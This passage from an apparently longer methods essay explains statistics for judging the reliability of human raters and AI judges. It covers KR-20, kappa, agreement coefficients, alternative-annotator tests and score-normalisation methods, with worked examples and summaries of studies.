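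**KR-20 = K/(K − 1) × (1 − sum of the variances of the points ÷ variance of the total scores)**

If the points are unrelated to one another, the variance of the totals equals the sum of the separate variances and KR-20 is 0.

Zhu constructed 210 short answers to 15 science questions. Each question had its own checklist of ten points, and each answer contained a random selection of them. In place of a missing point, the answer usually contained a decoy, a sentence about something closely related. Because Zhu decided what went into each answer, the correct verdict on every point, called the gold verdict, was known without anyone having to judge it.

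The judge was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It returned usable verdicts for 180 answers and got 4.72 per cent of the points wrong. Almost all its errors were credit for points the answers didn't contain. It accepted 10.4 per cent of the missing points and rejected 0.1 per cent of those present. For example, it credited an answer about refrigerators with mentioning an expansion valve when the answer hadn't mentioned one.

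KR-20 was 0.5223 for the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 for the gold verdicts. A judge that never made a mistake would therefore also have scored 0.52, so a developer who read that figure as the judge's reliability might reject even a perfect judge as mediocre.

The gold figure depends on how Zhu built the answers, not on any property of the judge. The average answer contained 5.51 of the ten points, so the variances of the ten points add up to about 2.47. The total scores had a standard deviation of 2.16, which gives a variance of 4.67. KR-20 is then 10/9 × (1 − 2.47/4.67), or 0.52.

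The match to within 0.001 is partly luck. If the judge had made independent errors at the same rates, KR-20 would have averaged 0.470. But its errors clustered, with 46 of the 85 falling in three questions. Several generous errors in one answer raise that answer's total, which looks like a real difference between it and the rest. The sample is also small enough that the true coefficients could differ by about 0.07 in either direction.

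A simulation shows the effect of the items more clearly. Zhu gave each simulated answer its own chance of containing any given point, drawn from a range centred on 0.5. All answers had the same chance when the range had a width of 0, while a width of 0.8 gave chances from 0.1 to 0.9, so some answers were much more complete than others. The table shows the average KR-20 for different rates of judge error.

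| Width of the range | No errors | 4.72% errors | 10% errors | 20% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.01 | −0.01 | 0.02 |
| 0.2 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| 0.4 | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| 0.6 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.33 |
| 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.46 |

At the real judge's error rate, changing only the set of answers moved KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68. A judge that made errors on 10 per cent of answers in one set got almost the same coefficient as a judge that made twice as many errors on a more varied set.

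Zhu therefore proposes recalculating every such coefficient on the gold verdicts. If the two values are close, the coefficient can't be evidence that the judge is good or bad. Two other statistics that people might mistake for the accuracy of pass-or-fail decisions also failed this check. At pass marks from four to seven points, one was only 0.54 to 0.68 on the error-free gold verdicts, and the other was 0.75 to 0.85.

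The check requires gold verdicts, and a developer who has them can count the judge's errors directly, as Zhu also recommends. The check mainly helps people avoid misreading a coefficient they would report anyway. Zhu points out that Junhyuk Choi and colleagues treat a reliability below 0.7 as a sign that a model lacks the basic ability to judge, although their reliability figure also depends on how varied the samples are.

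Running the judge twice wouldn't have solved the problem either. In a pilot with 20 answers, two runs produced identical scores, which gave a reliability coefficient of 1.000. Any judge that always repeats its scores would get that figure, however many mistakes it made.

The study's numbers may not apply elsewhere. Zhu tested a single judge on constructed answers that repeated the checklist's sentences word for word, so the task was closer to spotting sentences than to weighing an explanation. The 30 answers without usable verdicts included every answer to two of the questions, and counting all their points as errors would raise the error rate from 4.72 to 18.3 per cent. The central argument is much less vulnerable to these problems because it follows from the KR-20 formula, which has no term for the judge, regardless of which judge is used or how natural the answers are.

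### Answers with a known difference

F and the reliability ratio use only the rater's own scores, so they cannot show that S ranks the answers backwards. Detecting this requires outside information about which answer is better, and the easiest way to get it is to make a worse answer deliberately. A tester takes a good answer, damages a copy by reversing its conclusion or deleting a necessary step, and asks the rater to score both. The tester doesn't need to know the correct score for either version, only that the original deserves a higher one. Researchers have tested crowd workers this way using damaged translations.

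If there are no ties, a rater who guesses will score the original higher about half the time. With 20 pairs, a guesser would get 15 or more right only 2 per cent of the time. S would get nearly all of them wrong, which guessing can't explain either.

Food scientists have several tests of this kind. Sipos and colleagues describe the triangle test, in which a taster tries to pick the odd one out of three samples, two of them identical. A guesser succeeds a third of the time. Another test asks tasters to put samples in a known order, such as drinks with increasing amounts of sweetener. The score is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for a perfect order and −1 for a completely reversed one:

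**rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) ÷ (n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of samples**

Suppose we know that the four answers, from worst to best, are A, B, C and D. S's ranks are then wrong by 3, 1, 1 and 3 places. The squares of these errors add up to 20, so the rank correlation is 1 − 120/60 = −1. P's correlation is 1, but so is R's, because R's averages are in the right order despite the noise. A tester therefore needs F to distinguish P from R and the rank correlation to distinguish P from S. Four answers are too few for the correlation to mean much, though, because a rater guessing at random would get the order exactly right one time in 24.

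Badly damaged answers don't test whether a rater can make fine distinctions. Nearly anyone can tell a clear explanation from one with half its sentences missing, but a rater who supplies training feedback may have to choose between two competent answers with different strengths. Similarly, Zhu had to abandon an earlier, easier set of answers because judges from the same model family had correlations of 0.99 to 1.00 with the gold scores, which left no errors to study. A rater who fails a test with badly damaged answers probably shouldn't be rating, but passing such a test is weak evidence that a rater can make harder distinctions.

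Testers can make the damage progressively smaller, from a scrambled paragraph down to one wrong date, to find the point at which the rater stops noticing. The triangle test for wine tasters works on the same principle, since the samples usually differ only slightly. A pair of identical answers, with no damage at all, is a useful check for raters who choose between two. Zhu's decoys show that subtle damage can still have a definite right answer, at least when the question is whether a text contains a particular fact.

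The smaller the damage to an answer, the less certain it is that the damaged version is worse overall. Reversing a conclusion almost always makes an answer worse, but cutting an example might improve it. The tester may then have to ask experts which version is better, and the test relies on their opinion instead of a known difference. *Proficiency testing for sensory ranking panels* had a similar problem when 14 panels ranked five apple juices by sweetness. The expected order came from four of the panels, so a panel that got the order "wrong" had only disagreed with other tasters.

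## Agreement: does the rater match others?

When no answer has a known score, the usual check on a rater is whether other people give similar scores. But two raters can rank the answers in the same order and still give very different scores.

### Agreement in order and agreement in value

P's average scores for answers A to D were 2.5, 4.5, 6.5 and 8.5, and R's were 6, 6.5, 7 and 7.5. Their correlation is 1.0, the highest possible, because R's average rises by half a point every time P's rises by two. But R's scores are 1.25 points higher than P's on average, and 3.5 points higher for answer A. P and S, by contrast, both average 5.5, so neither is more severe, but their correlation is −1.0.

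If a developer only needs to know which answer a rater prefers, agreement in order is enough. Agreement in value matters if the developer pools scores from several raters or sets a pass mark. With a pass mark of 6, R would pass all four answers and P would pass only two.

Lin's concordance coefficient measures agreement in value. It uses the covariance, which is large when two raters' scores move up and down together by a lot:

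**concordance = 2 × covariance ÷ (variance of P's scores + variance of R's scores + squared difference between their averages)**

For P and R this is 2 × 1.25 ÷ (5 + 0.31 + 1.56), or 0.36. Subtracting 1.25 from all of R's scores would raise it only to 0.47, so most of the shortfall from 1 comes from R's narrow spread.

The intraclass correlation is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the answers. The absolute-agreement form counts a difference between the raters' averages as disagreement, and the consistency form leaves it out. Krippendorff's alpha compares the disagreement between raters with the disagreement expected if someone dealt out the same scores at random:

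**alpha = 1 − observed disagreement ÷ expected disagreement**

For numerical scores, disagreement is the average squared gap between two scores. It is 4.38 when P and R score the same item and 6.96 for random pairs of their scores, so alpha is 1 − 4.38/6.96 = 0.37. Alpha works with any number of raters and with missing scores, so it is convenient for sparse designs.

| Measure | P and R | What it ignores |
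|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 1.00 | Differences in offset and spread |
| Intraclass correlation, consistency | 0.47 | Differences in offset |
| Intraclass correlation, absolute agreement | 0.43 | Whether offset, spread or order caused the disagreement |
| Lin's concordance | 0.36 | The same |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.37 | Which rater gave which score |

The absolute-agreement form and Lin's coefficient would be almost equal if there were hundreds of answers instead of four. None of the five measures tests whether either rater is right, and all five tend to rise when the answers are more varied, as the reliability ratio does.

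In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?*, Han, Shin and colleagues (2026) used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to score one-sentence interpretations that five language models wrote of excerpts from interviews with mathematics teachers. The judge's scores broadly rose and fell with human ratings from model to model but differed substantially in size. The researchers conclude that such judges are better for screening out weak models than for replacing human raters. However, people rated only 12 interpretations per model. They also used different criteria from the judge, scoring how well an interpretation preserved nuance, for example, while the judge scored whether it was factually and logically correct, so some difference in the size of the scores is unsurprising.

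### Kappa when nearly every answer gets the same label

Many raters give labels such as "accept" and "reject" instead of scores. The simplest measure is then raw agreement, the share of answers to which both raters give the same label. Cohen's kappa adjusts this for chance:

**kappa = (raw agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)**

Chance agreement is the agreement raters would reach if each accepted their usual proportion of answers but picked them at random. Kappa ignores the size of a disagreement, so on a ten-point scale it counts 7 against 8 the same as 1 against 10, although weighted versions correct this.

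Suppose two raters judge the same 100 answers. Each accepts 95, and they both accept 90 of the same answers. Chance agreement is 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905, slightly above their raw agreement of 0.90, so kappa is negative. If each had accepted 50 answers, the same raw agreement would give a kappa of 0.80.

| Labels | Both accept | Only one accepts | Both reject | Raw agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
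|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lopsided | 90 | 10 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.905 | −0.05 |
| Even | 45 | 10 | 45 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.80 |

Kappa is negative because each rater rejected five answers and they never rejected the same one, so nothing here suggests that they recognise the same faults. But five rejections each are very little evidence. If the raters had shared just two of them, kappa would have been 0.37. The difference between −0.05 and 0.80 doesn't show that the raters in the second row are more careful, since they also had far more chances to agree on a rejection. Krippendorff's alpha has the same problem and is also −0.05 for the lopsided labels.

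### Balanced accuracy

If gold labels are available, correcting for chance is unnecessary. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, instead recommend averaging the share of bad answers the judge rejects and the share of good answers it accepts. If 95 per cent of answers are good, a judge that accepts everything has an accuracy of 0.95 but a balanced accuracy of only 0.5, the same as guessing.

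In one of their examples, two judges label 1,000 responses, 83 of which break a rule.

| Judge | Violations caught | Good responses cleared | Accuracy | Kappa with gold labels | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 63 of 83 | 784 of 917 | 0.85 | 0.38 | 0.81 |
| B | 47 of 83 | 848 of 917 | 0.90 | 0.42 | 0.75 |

Judge B has the higher accuracy and the higher kappa (the paper doesn't report kappa, but it can be calculated from the counts). Collot and colleagues prefer Judge A because they want to compare how often different models break the rule. A judge shrinks the true difference between two models, multiplying it by the gap between its rate of correct alarms and its rate of false alarms. If one model breaks the rule 10 percentage points more often than another, Judge A would show a difference of 6.1 points on average and Judge B 4.9.

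This advantage is smaller than it looks, because Judge A's many false alarms also make its results noisier. At 83 violations per 1,000, the two judges would be almost equally good at detecting a small difference between models from the same number of responses.

Collot and colleagues also ran 100,000 simulations of choosing one of three judges. They picked the judge that ranked models best 75.2 per cent of the time when they chose by balanced accuracy, and 67.5 per cent of the time when they chose by accuracy. But they drew each judge's two alarm rates at random between 0 and 1, so about half the judges were worse than guessing. The gap could be quite different for judges that developers would seriously consider. Balanced accuracy also gives the two error rates equal weight. A developer who thinks missing a dangerous answer is far worse than flagging a harmless one needs a measure that gives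 misses more weight.

### Comparing a rater with everyone else

With more than two raters, a simple approach is to compare each one with the average of the others. The rater's own scores are left out because including them can make the rater appear to agree with the group. In the example, the average of all four raters rises slightly from answer A (6.0) to answer D (6.4), and P's correlation with it is 1.0. Without P's scores, the average falls from 7.2 to 5.7, and P's correlation with it is −1.0.

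This result also shows how one rater can dominate an average. Of the other three raters, Q has no preference, R agrees with P about the order, and S reverses it. The average follows S because S's scores cover four times as much of the scale as R's. Adjusting for spread before averaging would make R and S cancel out, leaving no preference to compare with P's. Three other raters are too few when one of them scores backwards.

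More raters would help with that, but not with an error that most of them share. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (Resnick, Kong and colleagues, 2021) gives an example that works like this for 100 answers. The reference labels are wrong for 10 of them, so a rater who labels all 100 correctly matches the reference on 90. Another rater makes the same 10 mistakes as the reference and 10 others, and so also matches it on 90 but labels only 80 correctly. Nobody can tell the two raters apart by their agreement with the reference, however many answers they label.

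This could easily happen with chatbot answers. If most raters are impressed by a confident answer that cites a court case, a rater who looks up the case and finds that it doesn't exist will disagree with the group.

Using the majority's label as the reference causes a different distortion, because the judge's agreement then depends on the size of the panel. Suppose a judge accepts every answer in a set, and 60 per cent of people would accept each one. The judge agrees with a randomly chosen person 60 per cent of the time, with the majority of three people 65 per cent of the time, and with the majority of a huge panel almost always. Resnick and colleagues therefore recommend comparing the judge with one person at a time and averaging the results, at least where people's differences are legitimate. They also show that no panel size is guaranteed to give the right result when there is a correct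 answer but no way to find it out, and obvious mistakes do no more harm than subtle ones.

### Can an AI judge stand in for a person?

People often disagree, so an AI judge that sometimes disagrees with them may still be as good as another person. Several tests therefore compare how well the judge agrees with people to how well people agree with each other.

*Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, October 2025) tested 54 language models as judges. The models and three expert annotators compared 1,994 answers with reference answers and rated each one right, partly right or wrong. A model first needed a correlation of at least 0.80 with the average human score, and 36 models achieved this. The researchers then calculated each model's average kappa with the three people and its distance from the human average, in standard deviations of the human kappas. They called the 23 models within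 one standard deviation "human-like" and the four above that range "super-consistent".

The correlation test alone would miss a judge who is consistently too harsh, so the researchers added kappa. But their standard deviation comes from only three numbers, the kappas for the three pairs of people, and could easily be wrong by a factor of two. The paper also gives the average human kappa as 0.801, yet it places GPT-4.1, with a kappa of 0.792, 0.41 standard deviations above the human average. The researchers say that this average changes with the model in the group, but their formula uses only the human pairs, so it shouldn't change. These problems make the counts of 23 and 4 less reliable than they look.

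The researchers wonder whether highly consistent AI judges are more reliable than people or ignore subtleties that people legitimately disagree about. Kappa can't settle this, because a judge without random noise would agree with each person more than two noisy people agree with each other, and so would a judge that always copied the majority.

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a test that uses the leave-one-out comparison. The test removes one person at a time and measures how often the judge matches the remaining people at least as well as that person does, and how often the person matches them at least as well as the judge does. It then lowers the person's figure by 20 percentage points for an expert or 10 for a crowd worker, to allow for the higher cost of human work. The judge beats that person if its figure is significantly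 higher than the person's reduced figure, and it passes the test if it beats at least half of the people.

Suppose the judge is closer to the others on 20 of 100 answers, an expert is closer on 30, and they tie on 50. The judge does at least as well as the expert on 70 per cent of answers, and the expert does at least as well as the judge on 80 per cent. The 10-point gap is below the allowed 20, but not significantly (p = 0.08). With 200 answers in the same proportions, it would be significantly below 20 (p = 0.02), before any correction for testing several people. A judge can therefore pass even if the expert is closer to the others more often. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much the savings from using the judge are worth.

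Calderon and colleagues tried six models, including GPT-4o, on ten datasets. At least one model passed on nine of them with some form of prompting. The exception was MT-Bench, in which experts compare two chatbot conversations. It is probably the closest of the ten to training feedback. However, each MT-Bench item had only about two annotators, so excluding one usually left a single person to compare with.

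Lopsided labels can make this test misleading too. People rating whether summaries were consistent with their source gave the top score of 5 in 89 per cent of cases. A small model from the company Mistral also gave mostly 5s, and it passed the test for consistency. Yet its scores for the summaries as a whole had a correlation of only 0.12 with the human scores. A rater like Q who gave every summary a 5 would probably have done well too.

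The test works best when the same few people label many items. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) adapts it to sparse designs. The method takes three human labels for each item, replaces one with the judge's label, and checks whether Krippendorff's alpha falls, repeating this over many random samples of items. The judge passes if we can be confident enough from these samples that disagreement (1 minus alpha) has grown by less than 10 per cent. If alpha among people is 0.60, disagreement is 0.40, so alpha must stay above 0.56.

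With step-by-step reasoning prompts, judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations of judge and dataset. Counting each judge's best prompting method raised this to 95, but trying several methods also gives a judge more chances to pass by luck. One set of photographs had gold labels, so the researchers could check the test itself. The test passed eight of the nine combinations of judge and prompt that were at least as accurate as people, and none of the 36 that were less accurate.

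Passing this test is reassuring when the task is naming what is in a photograph, but Omar and colleagues acknowledge that the test can't detect errors the judge shares with people. Passing also means little when people hardly agree with each other. In their simulations, a judge that labelled at random began to pass when human alpha was below 0.1, so they advise against using the test when alpha is below 0.2. Human alpha was below 0.2 in most of their datasets of preferences between AI outputs, but it was 0.28 in MultiPref, which contains preferences between text answers. Replacing one person in MultiPref with Gemini 3.1 Pro raised alpha to 0.33, while using the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B lowered it to 0.12.

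Resnick and colleagues propose rater equivalence, which reports how many human raters a judge is equivalent to, rather than whether it passes or fails. They measure how well the labels of one person, then the combined labels of two, then three, predict the label of someone outside the panel. If two people predict 73 per cent of labels, three predict 75 per cent and the judge predicts 74 per cent, the judge is equivalent to between two and three people. In the paper's own example, the classifier is equivalent to 1.96 people. A poor method of combining labels weakens the human panels and makes the judge look better. The result also applies only to the group of people used in the comparison, so a judge equivalent to ten untrained raters may still be worse than one specialist.

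### Is a rater who disagrees a bad rater?

Developers who drop raters for low agreement, or give them less weight, rely on an argument like this:

1. Every answer has one correct score.
2. The other raters' combined score is close to it.
3. A rater who often differs from the combined score is therefore often wrong.
4. Ratings that are often wrong make training feedback worse, so developers should discount that rater.

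The argument works well for simple factual questions that people answer independently. If three raters are each right 80 per cent of the time and their errors are unrelated, the majority answer is right about 90 per cent of the time. A rater who keeps disagreeing with the majority is probably making mistakes.

The claim that the combined score is nearly correct fails when raters share an error, as with the invented court case. It can also fail when a task needs expertise that most raters lack. For example, the only lawyer among ten raters may disagree with the other nine about an answer on tenancy law because they are wrong.

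Many questions about chatbots probably don't have one correct score. Some people want a brief answer and others want a thorough one, and neither group is mistaken. Calderon and colleagues note that in labelling hate speech, often only one sensitive annotator, frequently from an underrepresented group, spots the offensive content. Removing that person would raise agreement but make the labels worse.

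A rater who is clearly wrong may still be useful. If S has read the scale backwards, a developer can reverse the scores instead of throwing them away. But if S prefers short answers, reversing the scores would turn that preference into its opposite, so the developer needs evidence beyond the scores to tell which is the case.

Showing a rater the same answer twice helps distinguish careless disagreement from reasoned disagreement. A careless rater's disagreements with others should mostly change the second time, while those of a rater with a reason should mostly stay the same. But a rater who misreads the scale may do so consistently, so stable disagreement doesn't prove that the rater has a good reason.

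Gold items help distinguish mistakes from differences in taste. If S gives a high score to an answer with an error that a specialist has confirmed, S has probably missed the error or misread the scale. If S gets such items right and disagrees only about tone or length, a difference in taste is more likely. The gold labels must come from checking the facts, not from a majority vote. Gold items can't show whose taste is right.

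A third sign is whether raters with something in common disagree with the rest in the same way. Random carelessness is unlikely to make one group consistently stricter about the same kind of answer, but a shared misunderstanding could, for example from badly translated instructions. It is therefore worth asking these raters for their reasons.

An AI judge's result can also change when groups are tested separately. Omar and colleagues divided the annotators of DICES-350, a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, into 13 groups by age, education, gender and race. Four judges passed when all the annotators were pooled, but only one of them, Gemma 3 12B, passed in every group. The other three failed among Latinx annotators. The researchers think pooling hid a mismatch between these judges and that group. They may be right, but a judge also fails this test when there is too little data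 to show that it is good enough, and a single group has fewer labels than the whole pool. A larger sample of Latinx annotators would help to show which explanation is correct.

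## Scale use: severity, spread and cut-offs

Raters who seem to disagree may only be using the numbers differently, as the television assessors mostly were. Brown and Daniel (1990) distinguish what a person perceives from the standard that person sets for each score in *Scaling of Ratings*, a US Forest Service paper that grew out of research on scenery. In one example, two people perceive three things identically, but one scores them 4, 7 and 10 and the other scores them 2, 4 and 6. Multiplying the second person's scores by 1.5 and adding 1 gives the first person's.

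### Habits in using a scale

A single figure for severity can mislead when raters' spreads differ. P is 1.25 points more severe than R on average, but R's spread is a quarter of P's. As a result, P is much harsher than R on answer A (2.5 against 6) but more generous on answer D (8.5 against 7.5).

Some raters bunch their scores together. *Two methods for the practical analysis of rating data* (2003) distinguishes central tendency, where a rater seldom gives extreme scores, from restriction of range, where the scores fall in a narrow band anywhere on the scale. R, who only gives scores from 6 to 8, has a restricted range. Other raters bunch their scores at the ends of the scale. A rater who gives almost only 1s and 10s has probably placed most of the cut-offs close together, so a small improvement can raise an answer's score from 1 to 10. Examination researchers have usually estimated severity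 first and then calculated an index of bunching from the results, but Jin and Eckes (2022) argue for estimating the two together.

Some raters also favour certain numbers. A rater who uses only multiples of 10 on a scale from 0 to 100 has eleven possible scores, and rounding can shift each score by up to five points. Rounding can also hide noise, because a rater whose impression varies between 68 and 72 writes 70 every time.

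Finally, the steps between scores may be unequal. A rater might move from 6 to 7 for a slightly clearer explanation but require something extraordinary to move from 9 to 10. Brown and Daniel describe how this happens at the ends of a scale. A rater gives the worst item so far a 1, then sees a far worse one and has to give it a 1 too, so that score covers a wider range of quality than the others. They recommend showing raters examples of the whole range before they start.

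These habits can change with what a rater has just seen. Brown and Daniel recount an experiment in which two groups rated different landscapes and then the same ones. At first the groups gave the shared landscapes quite different scores, but the scores moved closer together as the groups rated more of them. A rater's severity on one batch of chatbot answers may therefore not carry over to a much better or worse batch.

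### A narrow range with good discrimination

Suppose a new rater, T, always gives answer A a 6, B and C a 7, and D an 8. T uses the same three numbers as R but has no noise. T never places a worse answer above a better one and misses only the difference between B and C.

The main problem with a coarse scale is that it produces ties. If a noise-free rater uses 6, 7 and 8 equally often, two-thirds of randomly chosen pairs of answers get different scores. If the rater gives nine in ten answers a 7 and splits the rest between 6 and 8, fewer than one in five pairs get different scores. The share of ties therefore depends on how evenly a rater uses the scores, as well as on how many scores the rater uses.

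Still, a narrow spread sometimes comes from not seeing the differences. *Multiplicative decomposition of the scaling effect in the Mixed Assessor Model* splits a taster's spread into a general habit across all attributes and a sensitivity to each one. The same split could help interpret ratings of AI answers. A rater who scores accuracy, clarity and tone all between 6 and 8 is probably just cautious. A rater who uses the full scale for clarity and tone but stays between 6 and 8 for accuracy may be unable to judge accuracy, unless the answers are about equally accurate.

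### The assessor model

Sensory scientists estimate severity and spread with the assessor model that Brockhoff and Skovgaard introduced in 1994. It breaks a score into offset, spread × quality and noise, without a separate term for the rater's own view. *Taking individual scaling differences into account by analyzing profile data* (Brockhoff, Schlich and Skovgaard, 2015) proposed the mixed assessor model, which uses the panel's average score for each product because quality can't be observed directly. The model fits a separate slope for each assessor and treats any consistent departure from that slope as real disagreement about the products. A slope of 1 means the assessor spreads scores as widely as the panel does, a higher slope means a wider spread, and a slope between 0 and 1 means a narrower spread.

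Differences in spread are common. Brockhoff (2011), in *Sensometrics for Food Quality Control*, found them in 344 of 564 sensory attributes, using a test that would flag about 10 per cent by chance. The 2015 study used a stricter test, with a 5 per cent chance rate, and found them in 45.3 per cent of 8,619 attributes. Allowing for these differences raised the proportion of attributes on which products differed significantly from 60.3 to 66.1 per cent.

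Some of that gain may be false. *Critical evaluation of assessor difference correction approaches in sensory analysis* reports that the mixed assessor model can overstate the significance of product differences when some assessors are noisier than others, as R is noisier than P once their scales match. Some other corrections raise F even when the products don't differ. The study recommends calculating p-values by shuffling the data many times and seeing how large F becomes by chance. However, *The Mixed Assessor Model and the multiplicative mixed model* (2018) found that the mixed assessor model's confidence limits for product differences agreed well with those from a fuller statistical model.

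The panel average can also be a poor measure of quality. In the example of four raters, P and S cancel each other out, so the panel's averages for A to D are 6.0, 6.125, 6.25 and 6.375. Against these averages, P's slope is 16, S's is −16, Q's is 0 and R's is 4. R appears to spread scores four times as widely as the panel, despite having the narrowest spread of the three raters who separate the answers. It is therefore worth checking for reversed raters before interpreting any slope.

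### Stretching R's scores to match P's

To put R on P's scale, we subtract R's average of 6.75 from each score, multiply by 4 and add P's average of 5.5.

| Rater | A | B | C | D | Within-rater standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2, 3 | 4, 5 | 6, 7 | 8, 9 | 0.71 |
| R | 6, 6 | 7, 6 | 7, 7 | 8, 7 | 0.50 |
| R, stretched | 2.5, 2.5 | 6.5, 2.5 | 6.5, 6.5 | 10.5, 6.5 | 2.00 |

After the correction, R's average for each answer equals P's, but R's noise has also grown fourfold. R's two scores for B are now four points apart, and one score for D is off the scale. R looked steadier than P before the correction but is now nearly three times as noisy. F is still 3.3 because rescaling doesn't affect it.

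When a developer pools ratings, correcting for spread without also allowing for noise gives the noisiest raters too much influence. The average of one score from P and one stretched score from R has a noise of 1.06, compared with 0.71 for P's score alone. Giving P eight times R's weight would reduce the noise to 0.67, slightly less than with P alone, so R's score can still help a little.

### Four corrections and what they assume

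Subtracting each rater's mean from that rater's scores removes severity. P's averages become −3, −1, 1 and 3, while R's become −0.75, −0.25, 0.25 and 0.75, so the difference in spread remains. The correction assumes that raters differ only in severity and that all raters score items of equal average quality.

A z-score also divides the result by the standard deviation of the rater's scores. This also assumes that every rater's items vary in quality by the same amount, that the steps between scores are equal, and that the variation in the scores reflects quality. The last assumption fails badly for raters like Q. If every score is a 7, the standard deviation is zero and the z-score is undefined. If a rater gives nineteen 7s and then an 8 by mistake, that 8 gets a z-score of 4.2, one of the most extreme in the dataset, while P's highest score, a 9, gets only 1.4.

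Z-scores also fail when raters see different items. Suppose P scores only C and D, and a rater who uses the scale exactly as P does scores only A and B. Each score in the table is the average of the two scores a rater gave that answer.

| Answer | Scored by | Average score | Minus rater's mean | Z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | P's double | 2.5 | −1 | −0.71 |
| B | P's double | 4.5 | +1 | +0.71 |
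| C | P | 6.5 | −1 | −0.71 |
| D | P | 8.5 | +1 | +0.71 |

After the correction, C looks no better than A, and B looks better than C. The original scores were comparable, but the corrected ones are not, because the correction treated a difference between the answers as a difference between the raters.

Random allocation reduces this problem if each rater scores enough items. If answer quality has a standard deviation of two points, the average quality of two raters' sets would typically differ by about 1.3 points with 5 random answers each, but only about 0.3 with 100 each. If developers send the hardest prompts to specialists, allocation is no longer random, and the specialists' sets will really differ from other raters' sets.

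Matching on anchor items avoids the problem by using only items that both raters have scored. We fit a straight line that converts one rater's anchor scores to the other's, then apply it to the first rater's remaining scores. This assumes that the raters see the same quality in the anchors, that a straight line describes how their scales relate, and that both use the scale on other items as they do on the anchors. Brown and Daniel recommend using representative anchors and assigning the remaining items to rating sessions at random. Noise in the anchor scores also affects the conversion. R's spread relative to P's is 0.3 using only the first round of scores and 0.2 using only the second, so the same method would stretch R's scores by a factor of either 3.3 or 5.

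A variant in Brown and Daniel fits each rater's scores to the group's average scores and gives less weight to raters whose scores correlate weakly with those averages. It also reverses the scores of any rater whose correlation is negative, which is safe only for raters known to have read the scale backwards.

Percentile matching replaces each score with its position among the rater's own scores, so it can handle unequal steps. If the top tenth of one rater's scores are 8 or more and the top tenth of another's are all 10s, an 8 from the first counts about the same as a 10 from the second. The method assumes that the two raters' sets contain the same mix of quality. P and P's double would violate that assumption, and their percentiles would be as misleading as their z-scores. Percentiles also can't separate tied answers. If a rater gives 10 to a third of all answers, the scores don't show which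 answers are the best tenth.

All four corrections also assume that the differences they remove are unwanted. Brown and Daniel acknowledge that when two people's scores are linearly related, the scores alone don't show whether the people perceived different things or set different standards. They assume different standards, on the theory that perception is more stable. This seems reasonable for scenery but less so for chatbot answers, where a specialist may give low scores because the answers contain errors that other raters missed. Subtracting the specialist's mean would remove part of the evidence of those errors. Sipos and colleagues caution that removing differences in spread may also be wrong when the scores are meant to have an absolute meaning.

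The corrections often make little difference. Brown and Daniel rarely found that a more sophisticated method changed their conclusions when there were several raters and a sound design. *ELQA* (Behzad, Sakaguchi and colleagues, 2022) reports both average scores and z-scores for five sources of answers to questions about English. On each of the two criteria that people judged, the averages and z-scores put the sources in the same order.

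### Normalisation and the stability of rankings

*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger test, on machine translation at Google. The systems date from a 2022 competition, so their ranking is out of date, but the comparison of corrections is still useful. Professional translators marked errors in the translations as major or minor, and a formula turned the marks into scores. Three translators from a pool of seven for English to German, or six for English to Chinese, rated each document.

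The researchers repeatedly drew subsets of these ratings to simulate small studies. They then calculated the "stable ranking probability", their term for how often a second study would agree with the first about every pair of systems that the first had found significantly different. Agreement about only some of the pairs does not count.

They compared four treatments of the scores:

- No correction.
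- Mean normalisation, which multiplies each rater's scores so that all raters have the same average.
- Error normalisation, which then gives more weight to raters who marked more errors, on the theory that careful raters find more of them.
- Z-scores.

Z-scores gave the most stable rankings in the design the researchers recommend, in which one rater scores every system's translation of the same document and the raters share the work equally. But the improvement was generally modest, and very small for the larger English–German studies. Z-scores helped more when a few raters did most of the scoring, or when different raters could score different systems' translations of the same document, since a lenient rater may then happen to score more of one system's translations and raise its average. With different raters on the same document, mean normalisation helped slightly less than z-scores, and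 error normalisation helped little.

Changing the design had a larger effect. Giving one rater all the translations of a document roughly doubled stability for English to German compared with assigning each translation separately. Riley and colleagues recommend z-scores only weakly because z-scores help most in studies that don't follow their other recommendations. The simulations also assigned work at random, which prevented the most severe form of the z-score problem that P and P's double illustrate.

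The researchers acknowledge that a stable ranking isn't necessarily accurate. For example, a procedure that always ranked systems alphabetically would be perfectly stable. The study also ranks whole systems, where many scores average out. A reward model learns from scores or choices about individual answers, so a correction that barely changes a ranking of systems could still change many of the model's training examples.

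### What scores can add when scales are arbitrary

Wang and Shah (2018), in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, prove that reviewers' scores contain some information beyond their order, even when the reviewers' scales have no simple relationship to each other. A one-point step by one reviewer might, for example, equal an eight-point step by another. Many researchers had believed that only the order of each reviewer's scores was useful in such a case.

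In one model of reviewer scoring, every item has one true value and each reviewer always gives a better item a higher score. The scales can otherwise be arbitrary, even chosen by an adversary to cause as much confusion as possible. In the simplest case, there are two items and two reviewers, and each reviewer is randomly assigned one item to score. Neither reviewer has compared the items, so a method that uses only rankings has to guess which is better and is right half the time.

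Choosing the item with the higher score may do no better. If one reviewer is so lenient that even their lowest score beats the other's highest, this rule always picks the lenient reviewer's item. Wang and Shah show that no fixed rule can guarantee beating a guess, but a rule with some randomness can. It picks the higher-scoring item with a probability that grows with the gap between the scores, for example:

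**probability = ½ × (1 + gap ÷ (1 + gap))**

Suppose a lenient reviewer would score the better of two answers 9 and the worse one 7, while a severe reviewer would score them 4 and 3.

| Who scores the better answer | Better answer's score | Worse answer's score | Gap | Chance that the rule picks the better answer |
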